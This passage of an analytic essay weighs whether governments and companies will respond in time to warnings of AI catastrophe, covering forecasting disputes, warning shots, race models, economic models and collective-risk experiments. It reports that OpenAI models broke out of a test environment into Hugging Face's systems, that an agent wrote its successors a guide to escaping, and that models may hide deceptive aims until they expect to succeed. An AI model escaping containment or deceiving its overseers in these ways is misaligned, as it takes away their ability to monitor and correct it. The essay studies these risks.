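Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and previously for the institute, answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She also values numbers because people can see them change. On Metaculus, the forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This example supports forecasting wars, for which past wars provide a reference class, but existential risk from AI has no comparable reference class.

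One of Hickman's examples supports her case more than she intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts AI risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Few people would have spotted the contradiction if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

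Aryeh Englander made the most damaging reply in a comment on AI Snake Oil, as Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter was then called. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

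The podcast Doom Debates objected that the essay misunderstands Bayesian probability, in which a probability is a degree of belief and needs no reference class. That objection supports stating one's own estimate but gives a government no reason to adopt someone else's. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

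P(doom) depends on how dangerous AI is and how well the world responds, and the complaint about reference classes applies mainly to the danger, since nobody has watched a superintelligence escape human control. Governments have faced many other new dangers, and historians know roughly how long they took to act and whether it was enough. Those cases differ from AI in important ways, but they give estimates of the response a firmer basis than estimates of the danger.

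## The case for and against a timely response to warnings

The danger from AI will limit itself in the way Pichai hopes only if a warning comes before the irreversible event and people recognise it as a warning. Rival companies and states must then act on it together, and their response must be strong enough and early enough to work.

Suppose each of these five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone can therefore be optimistic about every link and still think the world has about a two-in-three chance of failing. To reach the 75% that the imaginary Ann assumed in the first section, each link would need about a 94% chance of holding.

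As with Carlsmith's premises, though, treating the links as independent gives too low a total if they share causes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be attentive, which gives each link a 95% chance of holding, or inattentive, which gives each a 65% chance. The average for each link is still 80%, but all five hold 77% of the time in an attentive world and 12% of the time in an inattentive one, or 44% overall. If the links always held or failed together, the total would be 80%.

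The pace of AI progress is probably the most important shared cause. If AI improves gradually, there will probably be more small accidents before a large one, researchers will have longer to study them, and legislatures longer to pass laws. Government competence is another, since officials who notice a problem early are also more likely to write a good rule about it. However, the total is lowered by the fact that early warnings tend to be small and easy to dispute, while an indisputable warning might come from a system that nobody could stop.

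### Sleepwalk bias

Optimists suspect that pessimists underestimate the chance of a timely response because they forget that people react. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert used "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of predicting disasters as if nobody would try to prevent them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster, and fears about the Y2K computer bug.

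Schubert suggested two causes. The first is that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will interrupt it. The second is that people don't always separate predictions, which state what they expect to happen, from warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. Someone who mistakes a warning for a prediction will think the speaker is more pessimistic than he is.

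Commenters replied with disasters that people had failed to prevent, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert answered that he had never denied such cases and was claiming only that people predict them too often. Another commenter pointed out that testing this would require a representative sample of past predictions, which nobody had collected.

Schubert later added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

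- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily see whether it is coming.
- They can see it, but it doesn't seem urgent enough to displace their other concerns.
- Conflict gets in the way, or everyone would rather leave the costs to somebody else.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people expected.

AI could meet all five, and Schubert named AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to see. He also guessed that people don't distinguish enough between dangers, so they expect too much sleepwalking where a response is easy and too little where it is hard. If AI is one of the hard cases, correcting for this error would raise p(doom).

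Sleepwalk bias also affects only estimates that leave out humanity's response. Ord and Christiano both say their main figures include what they expect people to do, so a reader who lowers those figures further to correct for the bias is counting that response twice.

### Will there be a warning?

In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would make a few discoveries and build an AI able to improve itself, and the rest of the world would notice nothing until it was too late. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, quotes this phrase and argues that events have made the scenario very unlikely, because companies are releasing increasingly powerful systems to the public over a period of years. The world has already had at least one alarming incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a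 test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face.

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, gave the best-known argument that warnings will come in time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in 2019, he said that AI systems would probably fail in small ways before they failed in ways that killed everybody. He could hardly imagine an AI causing extinction without deceiving people, because people would switch it off if they knew what it was doing. He would be very surprised if nobody had first seen such deception in a system too weak to cause extinction.

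Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future. His optimism depended mostly on gradual progress. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he thought the chance of doom was 70% or more. Together, the two figures imply that he gave such a jump at most about a one-in-seven chance.

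The difficult case is an AI that hides its aims well. If it can judge its chances, it has no reason to act on those aims until it expects to succeed, so the attempts people see will come from systems that judge badly. If developers train each model until the visible attempts stop, they may get a model that has given up deception or one that deceives only when nobody can tell, and both would pass the same tests. Shah admitted in 2019 that people might mistake deliberate deception for an ordinary error, and that he had no particular argument for why this couldn't happen.

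In December 2025 he gave Wiblin another reason for caution. He said that the abilities of AI models improve fairly smoothly, but that their tendency to misbehave could change a lot from one model to the next, because small changes in the later stages of training can have large effects. A model's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that its successor will behave well.

Matthew Barnett replies that researchers don't have to wait for an accident. They can build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. If deception proves very hard to detect, he expects evidence of this to accumulate and regulators to adjust. Such experiments can show that current tests would miss a deceptive model. But they can't show that ordinary training produces one, and a sceptical executive will object that the researchers put the deception there themselves.

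Shah also mentioned a route to disaster that involves no deception. People might hand over one task after another to AI systems that do them better, until the systems run the economy and people have little say in it. Each step could be popular, and there might never be an event alarming enough to serve as a warning.

### Smoke under the door

Even if a warning comes, people may disagree about what it means. Yudkowsky (2017) opens *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% responded when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of eight groups did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough. If students in these groups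 had each responded as often as students did alone, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they try to seem calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

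Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm until somebody was running one, and that until then experts could always dispute the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that if the inventors couldn't tell how close they were, outsiders have little chance.

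Yudkowsky was writing against people who wanted to delay safety research until AGI was near, so his prediction was more about signs of progress than accidents. Part of it now looks wrong. He expected the prestigious heads of AI groups to keep dismissing fears of destruction until the end. But *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. An official who worries about AI in public no longer risks looking foolish in the way Yudkowsky described.

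He was more accurate about the arguments over each sign. A week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, denied that the hack's real lesson was that AI had gone rogue, and blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The activist Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, thinks several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. The release of ChatGPT was a warning shot for her only because she had spent years working out what such a system would imply. An unprepared person could see the same release and think only that chatbots had improved.

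Governments could partly make up for the lack of a clear alarm by agreeing in advance on what would count as one. In the crisis exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants who had no clear triggers spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Frontier developers have adopted "if-then commitments", promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds that the thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Rivals and regulators therefore have to rely on the developer's own assessment.

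### Will people act?

Matthew Barnett thinks many stories about AI catastrophe assume an "inattentive humanity" that does nothing serious about the danger until it is too late. When he wrote this in November 2023, AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy, but it had already prompted an executive order from President Biden, a safety summit in Britain, a hearing in Congress, and a statement by leading scientists that mentioned extinction. He expected attention to grow with the technology, because people think ahead, often listen to experts, and don't want to be killed.

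President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so rules do not always get stricter as danger grows. But Barnett's broader point has held up better than the opposing view. He quotes a 2022 story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, and that an accident with a new technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them more. When something similar happened at Hugging Face, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its announcement, which fits Schubert's prediction better than Hobbhahn's.

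The reaction was still late in one respect. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the attorneys general cited reports of several "red flags" inside OpenAI before the hack, including an agent that had written its successors a guide to breaking out of the company's systems. People can get used to small incidents, and an AI company's staff see more of them than anyone else.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares used the Covid-19 pandemic to test the hope that warnings would bring a sane response. Early in 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to improve governments' handling of biological risks, as a practice run for AI. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, should be far easier to win than limits on AI, because the research had little support beyond a handful of scientists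 who found it interesting, whereas enormous commercial interests favour AI. A year and a half later he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This was some action, but it came over five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's spending.

One commenter listed examples of strong government action, including the responses to the Y2K bug and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Nunn–Lugar programme to secure Soviet weapons. The commenter thought a response depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally and whether they have a ready-made option. Another commenter, who worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, had found that policy easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI will require governments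 to perform better than they ever have, so examples of their usual best are not enough. Much of this dispute is therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe. If testing and monitoring would be enough, governments have often managed responses of similar difficulty.

Covid-19 is also a less decisive test than Soares suggests. Scientists never agreed on whether the virus came from a laboratory, so many politicians had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about research. Governments may have failed to respond because they didn't recognize the warning, in which case the pandemic is little evidence of how they behave when they agree on the cause.

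The world may get several warnings, but their outcomes would not be independent. If they were, three warnings that each had a 33% chance of leading to an adequate response would give a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Yudkowsky proposes a "law of continued failure", by which a country foolish enough to use a nine-digit number as the password to every bank account will not behave sensibly after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. In the earlier example of attentive and inattentive worlds, one failed warning lowers the chance that the world is attentive from 50% to 20%, and the chance that the next warning succeeds from 44% to 25%.

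This is too strong as a general law, and it fits poorly with the experiment that opens Yudkowsky's essay. Three quarters of the students responded sensibly when they were alone, so the groups that sat in the smoke were competent to respond but lacked a signal that it was acceptable to move. If governments are in the same position, one clear public warning could prompt many sensible responses that earlier, less clear warnings did not.

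Some writers think the world can respond to AI risk without a disaster happening first. *Warning shots*, a post written after the Hugging Face hack, argues that concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026 and that job losses could also create the will to stop AI. A commenter on Soares's post had cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks too low, whether or not any single event changed researchers' minds, because more than half of those in the newest survey want to slow or stop frontier development.

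### What developers do when they catch their own models

The first people to see a warning will often work for the company that built the model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, doubted in a 2024 post that catching a model trying to escape would convince its developer to slow down or withdraw it. The attempt might look like a meaningless error, engineers could retrain the model until it stopped trying, and competitors would go on selling theirs in the meantime.

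Shah took the opposite view in 2019, expecting researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of hiding the symptom and releasing the model again. His evidence was that a great deal of research on fairness followed once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair. Companies kept using the systems, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. But this makes fairness a poor precedent for catastrophic risk, because a company can fix a system already in use only if people survive its failures.

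Shah's comments to Wiblin six years later give Shlegeris some support. Shah said that Google's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it slower or worse at languages. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. When a problem appears after release, engineers mostly adjust the filters around the model, which are much easier to change than the model itself. Shah thinks outsiders should treat AI companies as apathetic, although he insists that they do care.

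A filter may be enough to fix a small problem. But if a model has learned to seek power, a filter blocks only the behaviour that somebody has already noticed and leaves its cause in place. It also removes the most visible evidence of the problem, so managers may sincerely believe they have solved it.

Commercial pressure adds to the temptation. A week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the hack.

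### Will rivals act together?

Shah was also fairly relaxed about AI races. In the AI Impacts interview, he rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side gains from being able to hurt the other. He argued that an AI catastrophe would kill its makers too, which gives every company and country a reason for caution. He also doubted that a race would have a definite end, because abilities keep improving and a small lead does not decide everything. Even if the United States and China both thought the winner would take all, he expected the risk of extinction to make them much less reckless.

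Shared danger is not enough to stop a race, though, if each side believes it is the safer builder. Suppose a company thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance. By winning, it would expect to cut the risk by ten percentage points. If an accident convinces the company that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had thought, winning becomes twice as valuable for safety, and the rival may reason the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a mathematical model of the race. Where the two sides are equally safe, the extra fear has no effect on the race. Only a warning severe enough to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for damage, slows the race.

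An impressive accident can also speed up a race by showing how powerful the technology is. A general who learns that an AI broke into a well-defended company may want either to ban such systems or to acquire one.

A commenter on Soares's post quotes Yudkowsky on why AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Only some countries can mine uranium, and bombs don't make their owners richer. AI makes more money as it becomes more capable, and nobody knows how capable it has to be to become deadly. Better software also keeps reducing the hardware AI needs, so controls on chips become less effective over time.

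A severe enough crisis might still overcome these obstacles. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, and that binding international rules could then follow quickly if the people involved have prepared. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports that many researchers agree a crisis may be necessary for rapid progress, but points out that relying on such incidents means accepting that some of them may do catastrophic harm. The crisis would also have to be severe enough to make rivals negotiate while still leaving them in control.

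### Will it be enough, and in time?

Matthew Barnett worries less about neglect of AI risks than about bad rules. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 to deter piracy, also made it illegal to break digital locks even when nobody was infringing a copyright. Critics think this discouraged research that would have made computers more secure. Frightened legislators could make similar mistakes with AI.

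A government can foresee a danger and still prepare for it poorly. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. But the government's plans did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, so they were of little use against Covid-19, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Governments that prepare for an AI-assisted cyberattack might be just as unready for an AI that deceives its operators.

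Time may be an even greater problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that more computing power can speed up technical research but cannot make governments pass laws or institutions adapt any faster, so a race weakens the legal and institutional part of the response. A commenter on Soares's post observed that campaigners consider six to ten years normal for a significant reform. If Christiano is right that much of the danger lies within the next three years, a reform campaign started today would probably finish too late. Emergency orders are much faster, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but restricting a product does not establish a lasting system of control.

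AI might also accelerate its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that this would leave less time to adapt, and recommends that governments prepare emergency plans and learn to use AI safely in their own work. Shah expects an intelligence explosion to take years, and thinks technical safety research could largely keep up because AI would speed it up too. He doubts that governance would keep up, because AI that is good at research may not be good at policy, and officials may not want its help. Shah, who gave one of the best-known arguments for optimism, now considers the speed of institutions one of the most important problems to work on.

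Governments may also lose the means to act before they decide to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this could happen: powerful chips could spread to too many places, better algorithms could let people build dangerous systems with less hardware, or somebody could release a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return has passed, so he recommends measures that have few downsides now and keep the option of restraint open. These would make sense even for somebody who thinks a halt is unnecessary today.

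### When confidence makes a response less likely

Schubert noted that predictions of disaster can be self-defeating, because people who believe them act to prevent the disaster. A warning that begins "if nobody acts" is less effective, since everybody assumes that somebody will. He suggested that this may be one reason people predict disasters. He added that optimistic predictions may also be self-defeating, because fewer people will deal with AI if everyone trusts others to do it.

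Suppose the chance of an adequate response is 90% when nobody expects one, and falls by six percentage points for every ten points of public confidence. The chance is then 42% if people are 80% confident, and 78% if they are 20% confident. Only a forecast of about 56% stays correct when everybody believes it. These numbers are invented, but they show how an honest forecaster could be wrong because people believed the forecast. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making conditional predictions instead, such as what will happen if governments do nothing and what will happen if they require safety tests.

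Confidence that the world will coordinate discourages action when one person's effort can replace another's, as when a donor decides that safety research already has enough money. But it encourages action when people's efforts depend on one another. A company that would slow down only if its competitors did is more likely to slow down if it trusts them to, and a government has little reason to negotiate a treaty that it expects everyone to break. Despair about coordination could therefore do as much damage as complacency.

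The effect of this confidence also depends on who holds it. A member of the public who trusts the authorities to manage AI does little to change the outcome. But regulators may rely on companies to test their models, while companies rely on regulators to stop them if they go too far. Pichai runs Google, one of the companies whose restraint everyone else is counting on, so his faith in humanity is reassuring only if he includes his own company among those who must act.

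### Observations that would help decide

The two sides expect different things to happen over the next few years:

| Link | Evidence for the hopeful side | Evidence for the doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Developers regularly catch deception in weaker models | A model that passed every test causes serious harm |
| Recognition | Rival experts and governments soon agree on what an incident means | They still dispute it months later |
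| Action | Each incident brings a stronger reaction than the last similar one | Similar incidents attract less and less attention |
| Cooperation | One company or state gives up a lead and its rivals follow | Rivals speed up when one of them pauses |
| Adequacy | Binding measures deal with causes and follow warnings more quickly | New rules cover only the last incident, and AI changes before they take effect |

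Hearings, summits and open letters are poor evidence that the world will respond to warnings in time, because hopeful and doubtful forecasters both expect them. If a hopeful forecaster gives a 95% chance of hearings after an accident and a doubtful one gives 85%, hearings should raise an undecided person's confidence in the hopeful view only from 50% to 53%. A company withdrawing a profitable model for a year because of something it found inside the model would be much better evidence. If the hopeful forecaster had given that a 30% chance and the doubtful one 5%, the same person's confidence should rise from 50% to 86%.

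Few writers on either side have made forecasts precise enough to score, but Matthew Barnett has. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as examining their inner workings or questioning them under varied conditions. If Congress passed such a law in 2034, he would have been right that humanity would pay attention, but on Christiano's timetable the law could come years too late.

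## Economic models and laboratory games of shared danger

Economists have calculated how much a rational society should give up to avoid destroying itself, which helps to show whether a strong response to a visible danger would be worth the sacrifice. Experimenters have tested how often people who would gain from such a response manage to organise one. They gave small groups money, told them they would probably lose it unless they paid enough into a common fund, and counted how many groups did.

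### Why a richer society might buy more safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect danger to be self-limiting. In its model, technology makes people richer every year but also raises the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe. A planner acting for everyone can lower that chance by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for early detection of new diseases.

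At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and need all of it. As they get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives, and their lives become more valuable to protect. Eventually safety becomes worth paying for, and the risk, which had been rising, starts to fall. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve. On this view, we may be living through a "time of perils", when we are able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to want to pay much for safety.

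The risk falls far enough for humanity to have a chance of long-run survival only under two conditions. One is that β is larger than α in the model's formula for yearly risk, which is proportional to A^α × x^β. Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves. Suppose technology doubles and people spend all the extra income on safety, so that x halves. If α is 1 and β is 2, the risk halves. If α is 3 and β is 2, the risk doubles, and people could hold it down only by becoming steadily poorer.

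The other condition for humanity to have a chance of lasting is that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. If γ is below 1, the planner is always tempted by more consumption, and the yearly risk settles at a constant level. At exactly 1, the risk keeps falling, but so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Most estimates put γ above 1, so this condition probably holds, but nobody knows whether the first one holds for AI.

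Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation in which γ is 1.5 and the yearly risk today is about 0.1%. The risk peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. With these parameters, their formula for the distant future has the risk falling by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. Christiano's estimate of 4% for the next year is about 40 times the simulation's present risk. If he is even roughly right, a response that depends on people gradually getting richer will come much too late.

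The model also implies that faster progress can make people safer, because they spend less time in the dangerous period. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year jump forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may be high.

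Neither result is an argument against regulation, since the planner reduces the risk through strict regulation. Both results also depend on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from having a technology, people benefit from moving quickly to safer ones. But if developing the technology is itself dangerous, each new step is more like a trigger pull in Russian roulette, and taking the steps faster doesn't make them safer. Christiano's fear of losing control to newly built systems seems much closer to the second case, for which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed ambiguous.

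### How much risk would people accept?

Pichai assumes that people who recognise a high risk will work together to prevent the catastrophe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has shown that they might sensibly decide to accept much of the risk. In the simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from a 1% chance of death equals the gain from 10% growth. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

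How long it takes to get from six to ten depends again on γ. If γ is 1, people have to become 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they need to become only 57% richer, so they stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2%, however, they should stop immediately, whichever value of γ is right. With γ at 1, doubling the yearly risk cuts the total risk people accept from a third to zero, which is an extreme version of the self-modulation Pichai hopes for. But people have to know whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, and the experts in earlier sections disagree by far more than a factor of two.

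In a second version of the model, people face a one-off risk when they start using AI. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for fast growth, or up to 29% if AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The limit rises because a longer life compensates for the risk of death much better than a higher income does. A well-informed society that believed this would go ahead even at the top of Hinton's range of 10–20%. A forum post that extends the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, finds a weaker case for accepting high risks once the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

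Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, so they should be more willing to take the risk. Even people who agree on the size of the danger might therefore disagree about what to do. A low p(doom) requires a response that nearly eliminates the risk, whereas the best response in Jones's model may leave quite a lot of it.

### How much would safety be worth?

In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop the AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His rough calculation multiplies three numbers:

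- The effectiveness of spending: if everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by at least 0.01% of its value, which gives 0.01.
- The size of the risk: 1% over the next two decades.
- The value of life: American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what a person consumes in a year.

The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP. For the United States, that is roughly $1,500 per person per year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so even selfish people should be willing to pay this much.

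Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. With his standard assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. But he also assumes that no amount of money could remove more than half of the risk, so this spending lowers it only from 1% to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

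Jones estimates that Americans made a sacrifice on this scale during the Covid-19 pandemic, giving up about 4% of GDP when the risk of death was around 0.3%. This gives some support to the expectation that people will respond to a concrete danger, but the virus was already killing people when they responded.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures ranging from extinction to enormous wealth under a well-behaved AI. They find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction and, if that chance could not be eliminated, might prefer never to build an AI that can do every job better than people. This preference reverses only if wellbeing can grow without limit, because a rich enough future would then be worth almost any risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

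Their own account of how AI might take over suggests why. In it, companies hand decisions to AI because competitors that have already done so are faster and cheaper, and companies that keep people in charge cannot compete. No planner chooses this outcome, yet all these economists calculate what one decision-maker would do on everybody's behalf. They mostly leave open how rival companies and states could come to act like one. A commenter on a 2019 forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised this problem with an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theory, arguing that a country afraid of conquest may spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is.

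### What happens when rivals decide

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the planner with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

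Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to describe how much the teams in a race mind losing. It is the same for every team in a race but varies between races. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds a successful AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

They compare teams that know nobody's ability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when each team's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2:

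| Race | No team's ability known | Own ability known | Everybody's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If two teams know neither their own ability nor each other's, neither has a reason to reduce safety. Lowering safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but would raise its chance of causing a disaster by the same amount. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all abilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead of its closest rival chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because the rival would overtake it if it were any more careful.

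Public knowledge of the teams' abilities can still be safer than private knowledge if the teams are fairly friendly and precautions matter more than ability. The formulas also leave out the effect of letting rivals inspect one another's precautions, which might allow them to agree on a higher standard.

More important for the response argument, every team in this race already knows exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, and would suffer from the disaster as much as anyone. The teams still take shortcuts, though they would learn nothing new about the danger from a warning shot. In the model, the risk falls when there is less enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are fewer of them.

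*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain number of companies, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because staying out would not protect them from their rivals' mistakes. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each improve matters in some circumstances, but the paper does not list fear alone among these remedies.

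### Six people and €120

The standard laboratory test of a shared danger comes from an experiment published in 2008 by the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues. They divided students into groups of six and gave each student €40. The game, as described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, had ten rounds, and in each round a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the rest of their money, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had left.

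A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 for certain if the others did the same. This table compares that with what players could expect if nobody gave anything:

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Kept after paying a fair share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target | Chance of disaster for a typical group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 | 45% |
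| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 | 45% |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 | 10% |

The last column multiplies the share of groups that failed by the chance of loss after a failure, as in the first section's formula for p(doom). Pichai is right that a greater danger produced a better response, but when the danger rose from 50% to 90%, the improvement only offset the increase, and the chance of disaster stayed at 45%. With ten groups in each condition, one or two different results would change these figures noticeably, so the exact match is partly luck.

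The groups facing a 10% risk behaved sensibly, since paying would have left them worse off. The groups that failed at 90% are harder to excuse, because cooperation would have made everyone five times richer. Those groups missed the target only narrowly, so most players must have been trying to reach it.

Paying in these games is worthwhile only if enough others pay. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, stress that each player invests with no guarantee that the money will do any good. Someone who pays early may encourage the others or may let them pay less. In a later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they thought it was going. Cooperative players became more willing to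 make up for missing payments, but determined free riders ignored the messages.

### Why it matters where the threshold lies

Milinski's players knew that they needed to raise €120. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know how much is enough. In their 2012 experiment, groups of ten had to contribute enough chips to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each player €15. Most groups avoided it when they knew that the threshold was 150 chips, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm, as long as the players knew the threshold.

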